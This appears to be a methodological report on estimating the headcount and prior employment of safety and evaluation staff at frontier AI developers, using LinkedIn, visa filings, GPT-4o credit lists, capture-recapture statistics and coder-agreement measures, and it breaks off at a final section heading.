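### Who is missing from LinkedIn

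Some evaluators have no LinkedIn profile. *Linking Survey and LinkedIn Data* (Al Baghal, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 26.2% of a random sample of people in Great Britain said they had an account in 2021. The odds of having one were 5.6 times as high for university graduates as for people without A-levels or professional qualifications, and people with jobs or higher incomes were also more likely to have one. Employees of AI developers are mostly graduates with well-paid jobs, so far more than a quarter of them probably have accounts. Women had 37% lower odds than men with similar jobs, education and income, and older people were also less likely to have an account. A count from profiles could therefore undercount women and older staff more than others.

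Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita also excluded people without an online presence from their estimate of AI workers, because their data came mostly from online profiles. They thought this would matter less in such a technical field. That is reasonable for software engineers, but evaluation teams also recruit people who know about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Stausholm and Garcia-Bernardo advise against using LinkedIn to study occupations that depend on anonymity, such as spies and hackers. Someone who came to a developer from an intelligence agency may have no profile, or one that says little about their earlier work.

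Some old evidence suggests that government staff are harder to find on LinkedIn. GZ Consulting's *Not All C-Level Executives Can Be Found in LinkedIn* (2016) reports that DiscoverOrg, a sales data company, searched the site for senior people in 2015 and failed to find 25% of top executives overall, 18% of those in law and 37% of top US federal officials. LinkedIn has grown a lot since then, so the percentages are out of date, but the difference between government and the private sector may well remain. The search also covered officials in office, not people who had left for technology companies.

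This would distort estimates of where evaluators came from as well as how many there are. Suppose a team of 15 has five people from government and ten from technology companies, and an outsider can find three of the first group and nine of the second. The outsider would count 12 people, a quarter of them from government, although the true share is a third.

Stausholm and Garcia-Bernardo recommend checking LinkedIn counts against another source. They compared the number of Deloitte employees on LinkedIn with the number on the firm's own website. For an AI developer, a searcher could use a team whose members the company has named, such as Anthropic's ten safeguards researchers in 2025. The searcher would search without using the list, then count how many of the ten turned up with enough detail to place them on a safety team. If six did, recall would be about 60%, and a count of 30 people found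 the same way would imply a true number of about 50.

But a test on ten people is weak. With six of the ten found, recall could reasonably be between 31% and 83%, which would put the true number between 36 and 96. The test would probably also overstate recall, because people a company names in an announcement are likely to be easier to find than their colleagues.

### Visa filings and code repositories

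Public visa records can fill some gaps. Before hiring a skilled foreign worker on an H-1B visa, a US employer must file the job title, pay and place of work with the Department of Labor, which publishes these details without the worker's name. In 2025 Business Insider used the filings to report on the pay of members of technical staff, according to a copy of the article on 1001rss. As with profiles, though, the job title usually doesn't show whether someone works on evaluations. The filings also leave out citizens, permanent residents and everyone who works outside the United States, and an employer can file for a job that nobody ends up taking.

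Rule changes make the filings hard to compare over time. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, a White House proclamation put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, and in October 2026 the Labor Department suspended a type of green-card filing by Microsoft and other companies. If an AI developer files for fewer workers next year, it may be hiring fewer people, or the same number but fewer who need a visa.

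Code repositories are better evidence of what someone does than professional profiles. When a developer publishes the code for an evaluation, the repository usually records who changed which files and when, sometimes with a work email address. Someone who has spent eight months fixing the scoring code of a biology test is very probably an evaluator, whatever their title. But developers keep much of their test code private, particularly for the most dangerous subjects. Some contributors use pseudonyms, and others are outsiders who fixed one bug.

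Matching repository accounts to profiles is also slow. Schons and colleagues counted public code as evidence of skill, but could not link millions of people's profiles to their code or papers. An outsider with a few dozen names could match them by hand.

### Legal limits and the danger of a roster

LinkedIn's user agreement forbids members from collecting profiles with automated tools. In a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, a company that sold analyses of profile data, a US appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public profiles probably didn't violate the federal law against computer hacking. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached the user agreement. A researcher who scrapes LinkedIn may therefore be safe from a hacking claim but not from a claim for breach of contract. Buying the data from a broker still leaves the question of how the broker got it.

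The practice is nevertheless common. Josh Bersin's *People Data For Sale* (2025) describes a market worth billions of dollars, in which hundreds of companies have copied data about people, jobs and employers for decades.

Data protection law applies separately from any contract. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK's version of it, a person's name and employer are personal data even if that person has posted them publicly. Anyone compiling them needs a legal basis, should collect no more than necessary, and normally has to tell the people concerned. Researchers may be exempt from telling everyone if that would take disproportionate effort, but the exemption has conditions. These rules can easily apply to a count of evaluators, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

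People might not agree to be counted from their profiles, even where it is legal. Al Baghal and colleagues asked the LinkedIn users in their survey for permission to link their profiles to their answers, promising confidentiality, and only 41% agreed. More people might accept being counted, since adding a profile to a total is less intrusive than linking it to survey answers. But an outsider who counts evaluators from their profiles normally doesn't ask them.

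The most serious risk is that a public list of names would help a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group decide whom to approach, threaten or trick into giving up a password. Evaluators may have access to unreleased models, know which safeguards failed, or have written tests about weapons. The people listed would also be easy to monitor. Y Combinator's *Crustdata*, an announcement on the start-up investor's website, advertises a service that lets customers watch any person on LinkedIn and get updates in real time.

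A roster of evaluators would also help recruiters, though this is a milder problem. Lasn argues that Anthropic's uniform title makes its staff harder to poach because outsiders can't tell who does what, and a roster would undo some of that protection. People might then remove details from their profiles, which would make the next count less accurate.

These risks are a good reason to publish totals and keep the names private. A researcher can delete the names once the matching is finished, or replace them with codes and store the key separately. Small totals can still identify people. If a table shows that one of a team's 15 members came from a national laboratory and joined in March, colleagues and former colleagues could probably tell who it is. Grouping origins into wider categories, or reporting "fewer than five", avoids this but removes detail that a reader might want.

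Keeping names private makes the work harder to check. Schons and colleagues published their code but only part of the profile data, so others can examine their method more easily than their individual classifications. A researcher counting evaluators could have a second person classify the same profiles under a confidentiality agreement, then publish how often the two disagreed. This would show readers roughly how reliable the count was without revealing anyone's name.

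## Combining incomplete lists into one estimate

No developer's contributor lists, papers or staff profiles name everyone who tests its models. A researcher can still get a minimum number of people by counting the distinct names across several incomplete lists. If the lists overlap, the researcher may also be able to estimate how many people are on none of them.

### Counting distinct names

The minimum is the number of distinct people across all the lists. In the credits for GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model of 2024, the safety block has 45 names and the system card list has 55. Twenty-three people are on both, so the minimum is 77, not 100.

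Adding up lists without removing repeats can overcount badly. OpenAI describes four phases of outside red-teaming for GPT-4o, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. These add up to 170, but OpenAI reports "more than 100" outside red-teamers in total, so many of them probably took part in more than one phase.

The minimum is valid only if everyone on the lists belongs there. Four of the 77 people also have legal or communications credits, and leaving them out lowers the minimum to 73. Each new list raises the total, but part of the increase usually comes from mistakes, such as two spellings of one name or people who left the company a year earlier. It is safer to choose one date for the count, drop the doubtful names and publish how many were dropped.

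This method can merge only lists of names. Zico Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and Glass.ai's figure of 373 for four developers came without names, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 77 either figure includes.

### From fish to staff

Capture–recapture estimates how many people appear on none of the lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. C. G. Johannes Petersen used it on plaice in 1896, and the ornithologist Frederick Lincoln described it again in 1930.

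Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. A week later she catches 80 fish, and 20 of them have tags. Since a quarter of the second catch is tagged, the 100 tagged fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake, for a total of about 400.

The method works the same way for people, with one list serving as the tags and another as the second catch. Epidemiologists use it to check how complete a disease register is, and to estimate how many people have HIV or use illegal drugs. In 2019 the American Journal of Public Health published one such estimate, of people who inject drugs in a rural county in Appalachia. No register covers everyone in such a group, but many of them appear on one list or another.

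The simplest formula is:

total ≈ people on list A × people on list B / people on both

For GPT-4o this gives 45 × 55 / 23, or about 108. The estimate adds about 31 people whom OpenAI credited under neither heading.

This formula tends to give too high an answer when the numbers are small, and it gives no answer if the lists have nobody in common. In 1951 the statistician D. G. Chapman proposed a version that corrects for this:

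total ≈ (45 + 1) × (55 + 1) / (23 + 1) − 1 ≈ 106

Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is the square root of 46 × 56 × 22 × 32 / (24² × 25), or about 11. If the method's assumptions hold, the true total is probably between 84 and 128.

### What the method assumes

The population has to be closed, meaning nobody joins or leaves between one list and the next. This is roughly true for two lists in the same document, but not for lists from different years. Suppose a team always has 100 members, and a list names 50 of them at random. A year later, 40 members have been replaced, and a new list names 50 at random. Of the 50 people on the old list, about 30 are still on the team, and the new list would include about 15 of them. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 15, or about 167, for a team of 100.

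The estimate also depends on matching names correctly. If a researcher failed to match three people who appear on both GPT-4o lists, the overlap would fall from 23 to 20 and the estimate would rise from 108 to 124. The mistake is easy to make. For example, one person on the system card list appears elsewhere in the credits with a longer form of the same first name.

The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Finally, it assumes that everyone has the same chance of being listed. If some people get credit for everything and others for almost nothing, the lists will overlap more than they should, and the estimate will be too low.

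There is some evidence of this in the GPT-4o credits, which also list who wrote the launch blog post. Nine of the 23 people on both safety lists (39%) helped write the post, compared with six of the 54 people on just one list (11%). If everyone were equally likely to be credited, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Prominent people were probably more likely to receive credits of every kind.

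If one of the two lists is a random sample, it corrects for some people being more likely than others to appear on the other list. An OpenAI manager could draw such a sample from a staff directory, but an outsider can't. Combining two LinkedIn searches would not help, because both would miss the same people.

### How much depends on independence

Two lists can't show whether they are independent. The credits tell us that 23 people are on both lists, 22 are only in the safety block and 32 are only on the system card list. The number on neither depends on how strongly the lists are linked:

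people on neither list ≈ φ × 22 × 32 / 23

Here φ is the odds ratio between the lists, which is the odds of being on the system card list for people in the safety block divided by the same odds for everyone else. If φ is 1, the lists are independent. If φ is 2, people in the safety block had twice the odds of being on the system card list as everyone else.

| φ | People on neither list | Total | Share of people outside the safety block who are on the system card list |
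|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 92 | 68% |
| 1 | 31 | 108 | 51% |
| 2 | 61 | 138 | 34% |
| 4 | 122 | 199 | 21% |

Every row fits the published lists equally well. The share in the last column is 51% for people inside the safety block at every value of φ, so choosing φ means guessing how much lower or higher the share was among everyone else. Raising φ from 1 to 4 adds about 92 people, which is eight times the standard error, so this guess affects the estimate far more than chance does.

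Two lists in one document are probably not independent. The same few people may have compiled both around the same time from the same internal records, and anyone they thought of for one list would easily come to mind for the other. The blog post credits also suggest that φ is above 1.

The estimate may also be too high. A lawyer who checked the system card was unlikely to be a core contributor to safety work, and such specialisation pushes φ below 1. Leaving out the four people with legal or communications credits lowers the simple estimate from 108 to 102. OpenAI's credits may also be more complete than the formula suggests. The company said that it worked with more than 100 people on red-teaming, and it names 97 individuals and three organisations, so it seems to have left out few of them. If it credited its own staff as thoroughly, the true total would be not much above 80.

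I find this last argument fairly weak. OpenAI recruited its red-teamers and would have had a list of whom to thank, but an engineer who helped a colleague for a few days might not be on any list. A total of about 80 would also mean that nearly nine in ten people outside the safety block were on the system card list, compared with half of those inside it. A φ between 1 and 4 is more plausible, which would put the total between 108 and 199.

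Both numbers estimate how many people did safety, policy or system card work on GPT-4o that could have earned them a credit, not how many worked on evaluations. They include engineers who trained the model to refuse requests, policy staff and people who edited the system card. The method can't separate these people from the evaluators because the heading is too broad, and estimating how many people are missing from both lists doesn't fix that.

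### What a third list adds

With a third list, a researcher can estimate how strongly two of the lists are linked. The people credited on OpenAI's papers from the same months on dangerous capability tests would be a natural choice.

Suppose that 38 OpenAI employees wrote such papers. Eight of them are on both GPT-4o lists, five are only in the safety block, ten are only on the system card list and 15 are on neither. Because all four numbers are known for this group, we can calculate the odds ratio, which is 8 × 15 / (5 × 10), or 2.4.

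The estimate assumes that the link is equally strong among people who wrote no papers. Of these people, 15 are on both GPT-4o lists, 17 are only in the safety block and 22 are only on the system card list. That implies about 60 people on none of the three lists (2.4 × 17 × 22 / 15). Adding the 92 people who are on at least one list gives a total of about 152.

Statisticians usually do this with a log-linear model. It treats the logarithm of the expected number of people in each combination of lists as a sum of terms, one for each list and one for each pair of lists that may be linked. Three lists have three pairs, and each link can be included or left out, so there are eight possible models. In the example, a model with no links gives a total of about 119, and a model with all three gives the 152 above. Researchers can compare how well the models fit the seven observed combinations, but a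 good fit doesn't prove that a model is right about the people on none of the lists.

The estimated total is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If 12 authors were on neither GPT-4o list instead of 15, it would fall to 137, and if 18 were, it would rise to 167. Including authors who don't belong in the population distorts it even more. If six of the 15 worked on capabilities and had no part in the safety work, leaving them out would lower the total from 152 to 122. A paper with only a dozen authors may have nobody in one of the combinations, and the formula then gives either zero or no answer.

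For most developers, even two usable lists are hard to find. The newer documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta don't show who did which task, so GPT-4o may be one of the last major models for which an outsider can try this using published credits.

### The published figures side by side

The other figures can be compared but not merged. The table lists the main figures for safety or evaluation staff that have a traceable source. It leaves out counts of job postings and the wiki's figure of 650 safety researchers at OpenAI, which nobody can trace.

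| Developer | Date | Figure | Who was counted, and the source | Type of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | 3 | Leader and early members of Preparedness, named by leopold | Part of core |
| OpenAI | 2023 | 24 or 73 | People credited with safety evaluations of GPT-4, without or with internal testers | Credited |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | 77 | People on either GPT-4o safety list, from OpenAI | Credited, but broader than evaluation |
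| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16 | AGI safety staff, from Fortune | Part of broad |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 15 FTE | Technical safety researchers, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Staff time, part of broad |
| OpenAI or other rivals of xAI | 2025 | "Dozens" | Teams similar to xAI's safety team, from Siddiqui and colleagues | Closest to core |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | About 200 | All safety teams, from *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* | Broad |
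| Anthropic | December 2024 | 11 | Frontier Red Team, from the Wall Street Journal via Ben's Bites | Core |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | About 15 | Frontier Red Team, from Goldman | Core |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | 15, plus dozens of contractors | Frontier Red Team, from Graham | Core |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 10 | Safeguards Research Team, from Anthropic | Part of broad |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 9 | Societal impacts team, from The Verge via beSpacific | Part of broad |
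| Anthropic | March 2026 | 119 | All safety roles found online by Glass.ai, from Olson | Broad |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30 to 50 | Two safety teams, from a team member | Part of broad |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 30 FTE | Technical safety researchers, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Staff time, part of broad |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | More than 40 | Safety team, from a reader of the same analysis | Part of broad |
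| xAI | 2025 | 2 or 3 | AI safety team, from Siddiqui and colleagues | Closest to core |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI | March 2026 | 254 | All safety roles found online by Glass.ai, from Olson | Broad |
| Meta | | None published | | |

### Why the figures differ

Differences in definition explain most of the large gaps. In August 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI had about 16 AGI safety staff, and that month OpenAI credited 77 people under the two safety headings of a system card. The safety staff can't have grown nearly fivefold within weeks. Some of the 77 may have left before the card came out, but most of the difference must come from the kinds of work each count included.

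Anthropic's objection to Glass.ai's count of 119 was also partly about definition. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, which reprints Olson's column, the company said that safety was "not siloed into one function". If engineers on product teams spend part of their time on safety, a count of people in full-time safety roles leaves them out, while a full-time-equivalent count would include the fraction of their time spent on safety. Anthropic has not published that fraction.

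Growth can be measured only where the same type of source counted the same group twice. At 38% a year, about the rate that Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported for their own group in 2023, a team would need more than six years to grow from 15 people to 119. Growth therefore can't explain the gap between the figure of 15 for the Frontier Red Team and Glass.ai's count of 119 for Anthropic, which were made only three months apart. But it can easily make an old figure wrong. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of Olson's column, mentions a March 2026 report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce that year. If it did, and if its safety teams grew at the same rate, Kolter's figure of 200 would have been well out of date by the end of the year.

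Mentat also mixes definitions when it contrasts two or three safety staff at xAI with roughly 200 at OpenAI. The xAI figure covers one small team in 2025 and excludes the leaders who oversaw product safety, while Kolter's OpenAI figure includes people who write policy and carry out investigations. xAI very probably had far fewer safety staff than OpenAI, but a ratio of 1 to 70 or more exaggerates the difference by an unknown amount.

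Errors are harder to identify, because a disagreement between two figures proves one wrong only if both cover the same people at about the same time. Glass.ai's results come closest to failing this test, since Kolter's 200 would leave only 54 people for Google DeepMind and xAI together. If they grew 38% a year, Google DeepMind's two safety teams alone would have had between 50 and 83 people by then, so the search probably missed people at one or more of the companies.

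Some errors are obvious without a second figure for comparison, such as the estimate of nine machine-learning researchers at Anthropic. To avoid repeating this error, Schons and colleagues recommended that future studies of AI developers use assumptions made for such companies or have language models read full CVs.

### A range for each developer

For OpenAI, a broad count of 175 to 350 people in May 2026 is defensible. The lower end allows for Kolter having rounded to the nearest 50. The upper end allows for Trust & Safety, a team he did not name. In November OpenAI advertised 17 jobs under that label and 22 under labels that roughly match the teams he did name. If staff numbers were in the same proportion, Trust & Safety would add about 155 people. Job postings are a poor guide to team size, so the upper end is only a rough limit.

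OpenAI's core count is much less certain. Siddiqui and colleagues' "dozens" suggests 24 to 99 people, though they may have meant another company. For GPT-4o, the credited count was probably between 23 (people on both lists) and 73 (people on either list, excluding those with legal or communications credits). The two ranges overlap, but they are too wide for that to mean much.

Anthropic's core figure is the best of any developer's. Its Frontier Red Team had 13 to 17 researchers in late 2025, allowing for rounding. That is a minimum for its evaluation staff, and no published number sets a maximum. For the broad count, 120 to 270 in March 2026 is reasonable. The lower end is based on Anthropic's claim that 119 was too low. The upper end is based on assuming that 90% of the people Glass.ai flagged belonged and that it found 40% of those it should have. Both percentages are guesses.

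The broad ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap, so the public evidence doesn't show which has more safety staff. It does suggest that safety staff make up a larger share of Anthropic's workforce, since LinkedIn listed about 2,000 people at Anthropic and 6,500 at OpenAI in August 2025.

The range for Google DeepMind covers only part of its safety staff. Its AGI alignment and frontier safety teams had 30 to 50 members in August 2024. By August 2026 they could have had between 30 members, if they stopped growing, and 95, if they grew by 38% a year from 50. This range excludes any evaluators elsewhere in Google, so there is no basis for a core count.

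The only range for xAI is the two or three people on its safety team in 2025, which is weak evidence for late 2026. Meta has published no headcount, so any range for it would be a guess based on other companies.

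## Classifying where each person worked before

A headcount of evaluation staff doesn't show whether a developer recruited them from its own safety researchers, its own capabilities staff or outside the company. To find out, a researcher has to look up the career of each person counted. The rules for classifying those careers need as much care as the search, because a handful of doubtful cases can change the result for a team of a few dozen.

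### From a name to an origin

The researcher first determines when testing became the person's main job. A profile that lists an evaluation job with a start date usually gives this date. Without one, the researcher can use a public announcement, or the person's first evaluation paper or credit. The researcher then finds the job the person held just before that date and codes it as a safety team at the same developer, a capabilities team there (including product teams), or outside the developer. If the researcher can't establish the previous job, they code it as "unknown".

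Outside origins then split into five groups:

| Group | Who belongs in it | A doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | People who did AI work at another frontier developer | An evaluator from a rival developer goes here, not under evaluation bodies |
| Evaluation bodies and government institutes | Staff of METR, Apollo Research or the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government | A firm whose main business is testing AI models also counts |
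| Academia | University staff and doctoral students | A university microbiologist goes here, not under biology |
| Security and software firms | Staff of cybersecurity companies and other technology employers | An engineer who worked on online maps at Google goes here, not under other developers |
| Biology and defence | Staff of biotechnology firms, public health laboratories, armed forces and intelligence agencies | A military cyber specialist goes here, not under security firms |

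A person's previous employer determines their group in most cases, because outsiders can check an employer more easily than a skill. The biology group therefore won't contain every biologist, so anyone interested in expertise needs to record it separately.

The exception for large technology companies follows a rule in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studied job changes between companies. The study counted a move as an AI move only if the job the worker left matched one of 213 AI-related terms. It also treated subsidiaries of one parent as a single firm, so someone who moves from another part of Google to Google DeepMind hasn't changed employer. For evaluation staff, it makes sense to code such a person as coming from inside, since frontier safety work now spreads across Google, but the researcher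 should state this choice because it lowers the share of staff who came from outside.

The academia category includes both professors and people who have never had a job outside a university. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new PhDs in AI go straight into industry, so new graduates could make up much of this category. Marking them separately would show how many evaluators arrived with years of research experience.

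### Why the record needs two fields

Suppose a developer hires someone from a university into its alignment team, and two years later she moves to evaluations. Her origin, as defined here, is a safety team at the same developer, because that is where she worked just before evaluations. An outsider who sees only a profile listing the university and then the developer would probably code her as academia.

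Everyone at a company joined it from outside at some point, so a researcher who recorded only each person's route into the company would find that 100% of evaluation staff came from outside at every developer. Recording only each person's previous team would hide where they came from before joining the company. For example, a developer might staff its evaluations entirely from its safety teams, while those teams recruited almost everyone from universities.

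Studies of careers usually record only changes of employer. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) counts a professor as having moved only if none of this year's employers is among last year's, so changes inside a university don't count. Rules like this can identify a person's route but not their previous team. Identifying the team requires evidence of what the person did inside the company, such as dated team pages, papers, or older credits grouped by task.

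### Where the records mislead

Vague job titles hide a person's previous team more often than they hide whether the person was hired from outside or transferred internally. If a profile lists "Member of Technical Staff" at another developer, the researcher can still code the person as an outside hire. If the person has held that title at the same developer throughout, they could have come from a safety team or a capabilities team, or have tested models since their first day. Tracing will therefore tend to find outside hires more easily than transfers. Some people from intelligence agencies have no profile at all, which has the opposite effect, but they are probably fewer than the transfers at a developer that often moves staff between teams.

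When classifying a small team, it is better to leave people with vague titles as unknown than to give them a default code, because the default could decide the result. Li and colleagues counted jobs with no usable title or description as non-AI, which is a practical choice for a database of 535 million employment records.

Credits often appear long after people start evaluation work, which makes their previous jobs harder to identify. A system card published in January may be the first to credit someone who left a capabilities team the previous March. A researcher who took January as the start date would look for the job held in December and find evaluation work instead of the capabilities job. A better method is to search backwards from the first credit for the last record of different work, and to mark the case as doubtful if the two are more than about a year apart.

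The affiliations listed on papers can also be out of date. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked people who had published AI papers to confidential US Census job records. It counted a match if the person had worked for the listed institution within two years before or after publication. That margin is fine for deciding whether someone worked at a particular university, but an employee of an AI developer could change teams twice in that time. Academics who moved to industry also published about 65% fewer papers a year, so evaluation staff who came from universities may have published little since joining a developer.

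Whether to count people who have left depends on the question. Suppose a team recruited ten people from capabilities teams over two years and seven of them went back. A list of current members would include only three of them, and an outsider might conclude that the developer seldom recruits from capabilities teams. A list of everyone who joined would include all ten.

Some people return to a company they once left. Fortune (2024) reported that one of xAI's founding engineers had gone back to OpenAI. Someone who returned this way to an evaluation job would be classified as coming from another developer, but a separate mark for returners would record that they had worked at the company before.

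A list of where a team's members worked before can go out of date within months as people leave. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on xAI's Grok models had left since SpaceX acquired the company in February.

Part-time moves need a rule too, and existing studies use different ones. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, used LinkedIn to trace 211 AI professors at North American universities who joined companies or founded start-ups between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 141 left their university completely and 70 kept a post there. Gofman and Jin counted all of them and dated each move from the first day at the company. The rule in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* would miss the 70 who kept a university post, a third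 of the total.

Akcigit and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning each researcher to their highest-paying job. Outsiders can't see pay, but they can often judge where someone spends most of their time. An article reposted by Jewish World Review in July 2026 mentions several academics on leave from their universities, some at Google and Anthropic. An academic on leave who tests models full time counts as evaluation staff, with academia as the origin, but a professor who advises a developer one day a week does not count. An engineer who still spends half the week on a capabilities team has no previous team yet, and should be left out of the distribution of previous teams until testing takes up most of their time.

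### When two coders disagree

Two people should each classify every person on the team without seeing the other's answers. For example, they might be able to trace 30 members of a team of 45.

| | Coder B: outside | Coder B: safety team | Coder B: capabilities team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: outside** | 19 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| **Coder A: safety team** | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| **Coder A: capabilities team** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
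| **Total** | 19 | 6 | 5 | 30 |

They agree on 25 of the 30 people, or 83%. But they would agree on many of them by luck, since both use the code "outside" about two-thirds of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement is the product of the two coders' totals for each code, summed over the codes and divided by 30 squared. Here it is (20 × 19 + 7 × 6 + 3 × 5) / 900, or 0.486. Kappa is then (0.833 − 0.486) / (1 − 0.486), or about 0.68. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat anything above 0.6 as good, but with only 30 people the true value could plausibly lie between 0.4 and 0.9.

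Kappa also doesn't show where the coders disagree. In four of the five disagreements here, one coder chose a safety team and the other chose a capabilities team. The coders nearly agree on how many people came from outside (20 and 19), but Coder A counts three people from capabilities teams and Coder B counts five. Readers who want to know how much a developer draws on its capabilities staff should therefore see the whole table. The coders can settle the five cases by discussion or by asking a third person, but they should publish the kappa calculated before doing so.

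### Bounds for people nobody can trace

If the coders settle on Coder A's answers, 20 of the 30 people they traced (67%) count as coming from outside. That share holds for the whole team only if the 15 untraced people came from outside at the same rate, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did.

Worst-case bounds avoid the assumption. The outside share is lowest if none of the 15 came from outside, which gives 20 / 45, or 44%, and highest if all of them did, which gives 35 / 45, or 78%.

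| Origin | People traced | Share of the 30 traced | Lowest share of all 45 | Highest share of all 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 20 | 67% | 44% | 78% |
| Safety team at the same developer | 7 | 23% | 16% | 49% |
| Capabilities team at the same developer | 3 | 10% | 7% | 40% |

The highest shares can't all be true at once, because each one counts the same 15 untraced people. Those 15 are 33% of the team, so every range is 33 percentage points wide, and data on the other 30 can't narrow it. The bounds also show the risk of using default codes. A researcher who recorded the 15 as "not outside" would report 44% as a finding, when it is only the lowest possible share from outside.

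Partial information about the untraced people can narrow the range. Suppose company talks and older papers show that five of the 15 untraced people had worked at the developer for at least two years before their first evaluation credit. They probably transferred from another team, even if nobody knows which, so the highest outside share falls to 30 / 45, or 67%. If four others announced that they were joining to run evaluations, the lowest share rises to 24 / 45, or 53%. Together, these details narrow the range from 33 percentage points to 13.

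The bounds hold only if the total of 45 is right. If the team has 60 members and 15 of them appear on no list, the outside share could be anywhere from 33% to 83%.

### The interval for a small share

Small shares are also sensitive to chance. Three of the 30 traced people, or 10%, came from capabilities teams. If one of them had taken a different job, the share would be 7%.

The textbook 95% interval for 3 out of 30 runs from −1% to 21%, which can't be right, since a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works better for small numbers:

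(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.1), n is the number of people (30) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 3% to 26%. This interval describes the developer's general tendency to recruit from capabilities teams, treating these 30 people as a sample of its recruits. The range is narrower for the 45 people on the team, because the researcher already knows where 30 of them worked. If those 30 were a random sample of the 45, between three and nine members of the team (7% to 20%) came from capabilities teams.

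The people whose previous employers could be traced are not a random sample, because internal transfers are harder to trace than outside hires. The worst-case range of 7% to 40% is therefore safer to publish for the team, while the Wilson interval is more useful for comparing two years. If the share doubled from 3 in 30 to 6 in 30, chance could easily explain the change, because the second year's interval of 10% to 37% would overlap heavily with the first year's.

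If the researcher finds nobody from a particular origin, dividing 3 by the number of people traced gives a rough upper limit on the true rate. Under this "rule of three", finding nobody among 30 people is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

### What career-tracing studies have found

News organisations have used public records to trace where staff at AI developers worked before, but each count covered only one previous employer. In 2025 The Information used posts and profiles on LinkedIn and X to report that xAI had hired at least 40 former Google employees since its founding in 2023, including at least 19 researchers and engineers who joined in 2025. Electrek's *Elon Musk continues to siphon Tesla talent to train xAI's Grok* (2024) counted over a dozen former Tesla employees at xAI from their LinkedIn profiles.

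These counts are sound as minimums, but neither comes with a total, so they don't show what share of xAI's staff came from Google or Tesla. "Former Google employee" may also include people who worked elsewhere between Google and xAI, whose origin would not be Google. The larger problem is that a reporter who searches for people from Google or Tesla misses everyone who came from other places. Estimating the distribution of origins requires listing the team's members first, then finding where each of them worked before.

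Academic studies of researchers moving from universities to industry start from a defined group. Akcigit and colleagues followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States and found that 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. The share of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% at the start of the 2010s to 3.4% in the early 2020s. Akcigit and colleagues used official employment records, which cover people who stop publishing, but they could match only 63% of author records to a person, partly because many papers give just an initial for a name.

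Studies based only on papers lose track of people who stop publishing. Akcigit and colleagues point out that academics who move to industry publish so much less that they drop out of the data just when it would be most interesting to follow them. Tracing evaluation staff through papers alone would have the same problem, and would also miss people who came from jobs where nobody publishes.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, measured the flow of AI researchers between universities and industry and studied its causes. Jurowetzki and others (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, concluded that young, highly cited academics at leading institutions are the most likely to leave. According to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, in their model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers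 were 100 times more likely to move the following year than those ten years in with average citations. The ratio compares two extremes, so it doesn't mean that most young, highly cited researchers leave. It suggests that evaluation staff from universities often have a visible record, which would make academia easier to trace than most other origins and inflate its share among the people traced.

Gofman and Jin's procedure is the closest to what is needed to count evaluation staff. They searched for profiles by keyword and by the names of conference reviewers, which gave 14,532 profiles, then removed people who had never held a tenured or tenure-track post, which left 4,086. They read these for a new or additional employer and found 211 departures, rising from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of the 211 professors. The profiles covered 71% of the AI professors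 at four universities they checked. If they missed departures at the same rate, the true total would be closer to 300.

Li and colleagues traced the broadest set of moves, between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of companies that hired the most AI workers made 73% of all AI hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. The study stopped at 2022 because the data on later moves were poor. This seriously limits its use for studying evaluation staff, since OpenAI announced its Preparedness team only in October 2023. None of these studies recorded which team within a company a person left, so they give a rough benchmark for the share of evaluation staff who came from universities, but not for the share who came from safety or capabilities teams.

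## What the records show about where evaluation staff came from

OpenAI is the only frontier developer whose published credits allow even a rough check of where its evaluation staff worked before. It grouped names by task for GPT-4 in March 2023 and for GPT-4o in August 2024, so an outsider can check whether people on the second list also appear on the first. For other developers, and for people who have joined OpenAI since then, most of the evidence is press coverage of individual moves.

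### Matching two sets of credits

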